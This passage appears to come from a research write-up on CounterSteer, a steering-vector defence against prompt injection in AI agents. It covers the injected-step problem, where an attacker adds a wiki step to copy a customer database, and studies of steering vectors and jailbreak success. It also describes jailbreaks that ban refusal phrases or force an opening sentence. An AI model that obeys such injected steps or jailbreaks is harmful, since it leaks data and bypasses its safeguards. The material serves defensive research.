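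A better steering vector can't distinguish a legitimate instruction from an injected one if the text is identical. Suppose the manual for the backup server is a wiki page. Step 4 tells the agent to copy the logs to one address, and step 5 tells it to copy the customer database to another. The administrator may have written both steps, or an attacker may have added step 5. If the page reads the same either way, the model receives the same input, and an edit that depends only on that input will have the same effect. CounterSteer subtracts one vector from every token of the page, so changing its strength weakens or spares both steps together. A mask could hide step 5 alone, but something else would have to select that step.

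That decision depends on who wrote the step and how far the user meant to trust them. An application might have this information in its editing records, or it could ask the user to confirm the transfer. Origin checks such as ROPE use such records. Switching steering off for documents the user has named would protect the legitimate steps, but it would also remove steering as a defence against an attacker who can edit those documents.

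### Effects on refusal and safety

A vector fitted for one purpose can unintentionally change other behaviour. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether steering makes models easier to jailbreak. They built vectors from the difference in activations between two answers to the same multiple-choice question, one showing a trait such as sycophancy or openness and one not. They then steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them 100 harmful requests, plainly or with one of two simple jailbreaks. The jailbreaks either forbade apologies and common refusal phrases or made the model start its reply with a set sentence.

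Depending on the trait, steering raised jailbreak success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points. A trait's effect was hard to predict from its meaning. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them safer.

Geometry predicted the effect better. Li and colleagues estimated a refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for each model from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. On five of the six models, the cosine between a steering vector and this direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect under the second jailbreak. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it accounted for almost none. Removing the overlap reduced the side effect. In symbols, a vector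 $\mathbf{v}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

With $\mathbf{v} = (-3, 4)$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (1, 0)$, the original vector pushes the model 3 units away from refusal. The corrected vector, $(0, 4)$, doesn't push it toward or away from refusal.

A defence against injections might make a model refuse more or less often. If resisting an injection and refusing a harmful request share part of their representation, CounterSteer would push the model towards refusing more, but there is little sign of that so far. In three of the four sets in Russinovich's held-out tests on gpt-oss-20b, the defended model failed to act on clean inputs no more often than the undefended model. In the fourth, 3 of 52 defended runs ended without an action, compared with none of the undefended runs. Two of the three were repetitive loops, and none was a refusal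 of the user's task.

CounterSteer also never edits the user's message, so a harmful request in it reaches the model unaltered. Li and colleagues did not confine their vectors to retrieved text, so their results may exaggerate the risk for a defence that does. But once the agent has read a tool result, its reply draws on steered text, and the effect on refusals then needs to be tested separately.

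### Repetition, long conversations and ways to reduce the cost

The loops on multiple-choice questions are consistent with Herbster and colleagues' finding that a fixed shift increased repetition within replies and reduced coherence over ten turns. Unlike that shift, CounterSteer doesn't edit generated tokens, but its edits stay in the cache, so they accumulate as an agent reads successive tool results.

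Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, blame part of the usual damage on steering the whole sequence. Their method edits only a few tokens of the prompt, during prefill, and trains the vector instead of calculating it from averages. It also trains the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $\mathbf{v}$, so that nobody has to search for a suitable strength afterwards. At each training step, the change in the product $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ is

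$$\Delta(\alpha\mathbf{v}) = (\Delta\alpha)\,\mathbf{v} + \alpha\,(\Delta\mathbf{v}) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta\mathbf{v})$$

For training to remain stable as models get wider, each of the three terms has to stay at a moderate size. Bao and colleagues show that this requires the learning rate for the strength to scale as $\sqrt{n}$ and the rate for the direction to scale as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the model's width. A developer still has to tune the learning rates and starting sizes, but only once for a given layer of a model.

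On AxBench, which tests whether a model works a chosen concept into its answers, the prompt-only vectors outperformed vectors applied to the whole sequence. They also gave a better balance between general ability and resistance to attempts to suppress the concept. The effect could survive contexts of about 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, but a single web page can be longer. The method was used to add a concept to a reply, with no injection involved, so the results support CounterSteer's choice to edit only during prefill but don't show that editing a few tokens would be enough to stop an attack.

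*AlphaSteer* (2025) is designed to spare harmless inputs by calculating a different shift for each activation. It learns a matrix $\Delta$ and changes $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{h} + \lambda\Delta\mathbf{h}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength. A null-space constraint keeps $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ near zero for the harmless examples, while training makes it approximate a refusal vector for malicious ones. Against jailbreaks, its average defence success rate exceeded 90%, close to that of applying the refusal vector directly. In a pilot for CounterSteer, however, it did worse than the fixed vector. Prompt injection is also a harder case for the constraint because the steps in a manual and an attacker's command can have similar activations, so training the matrix to leave the manual's activations unchanged could also leave the command's nearly unchanged.

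### Checks before deployment

Results from one model are a poor guide to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many gained nothing or got worse. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing a model's predictions at different layers. It raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32% on Llama 7B but lowered it from 44% to 39% on Qwen 2 72B. A deployer should therefore run these checks on the model and settings they intend to use:

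1. To measure general disturbance, run several hundred ordinary tasks with and without the defence, and count lost and gained tasks separately. If other software reads the output, score the exact characters the model wrote.
2. Repeat those tasks at lower strengths and with several random directions of the same size. If the random directions do as much damage, look for a vector that works with a smaller shift.
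3. Put questions inside tool results and move the correct answer through every position on the list. Count replies that loop or run out of tokens as failures.
4. Have people check names, dates and amounts in defended summaries against the original emails. Run the undefended model twice on the same emails to see how much its summaries vary anyway.
5. Ask for translations and edits of harmless emails that contain commands, and check that every sentence survives.
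6. Give the agent manuals it is supposed to follow, with and without an attacker's extra step, and record how many legitimate steps it completes. If a wrong step could do serious harm, require confirmation or an origin check whatever the result.
7. Measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests after the agent has read a steered tool result. The cosine with the model's refusal direction is a cheap early warning, but it can't replace this test.
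8. Run conversations as long as those expected in use, with as many tool results, and look for repetition and forgotten details in the later turns.
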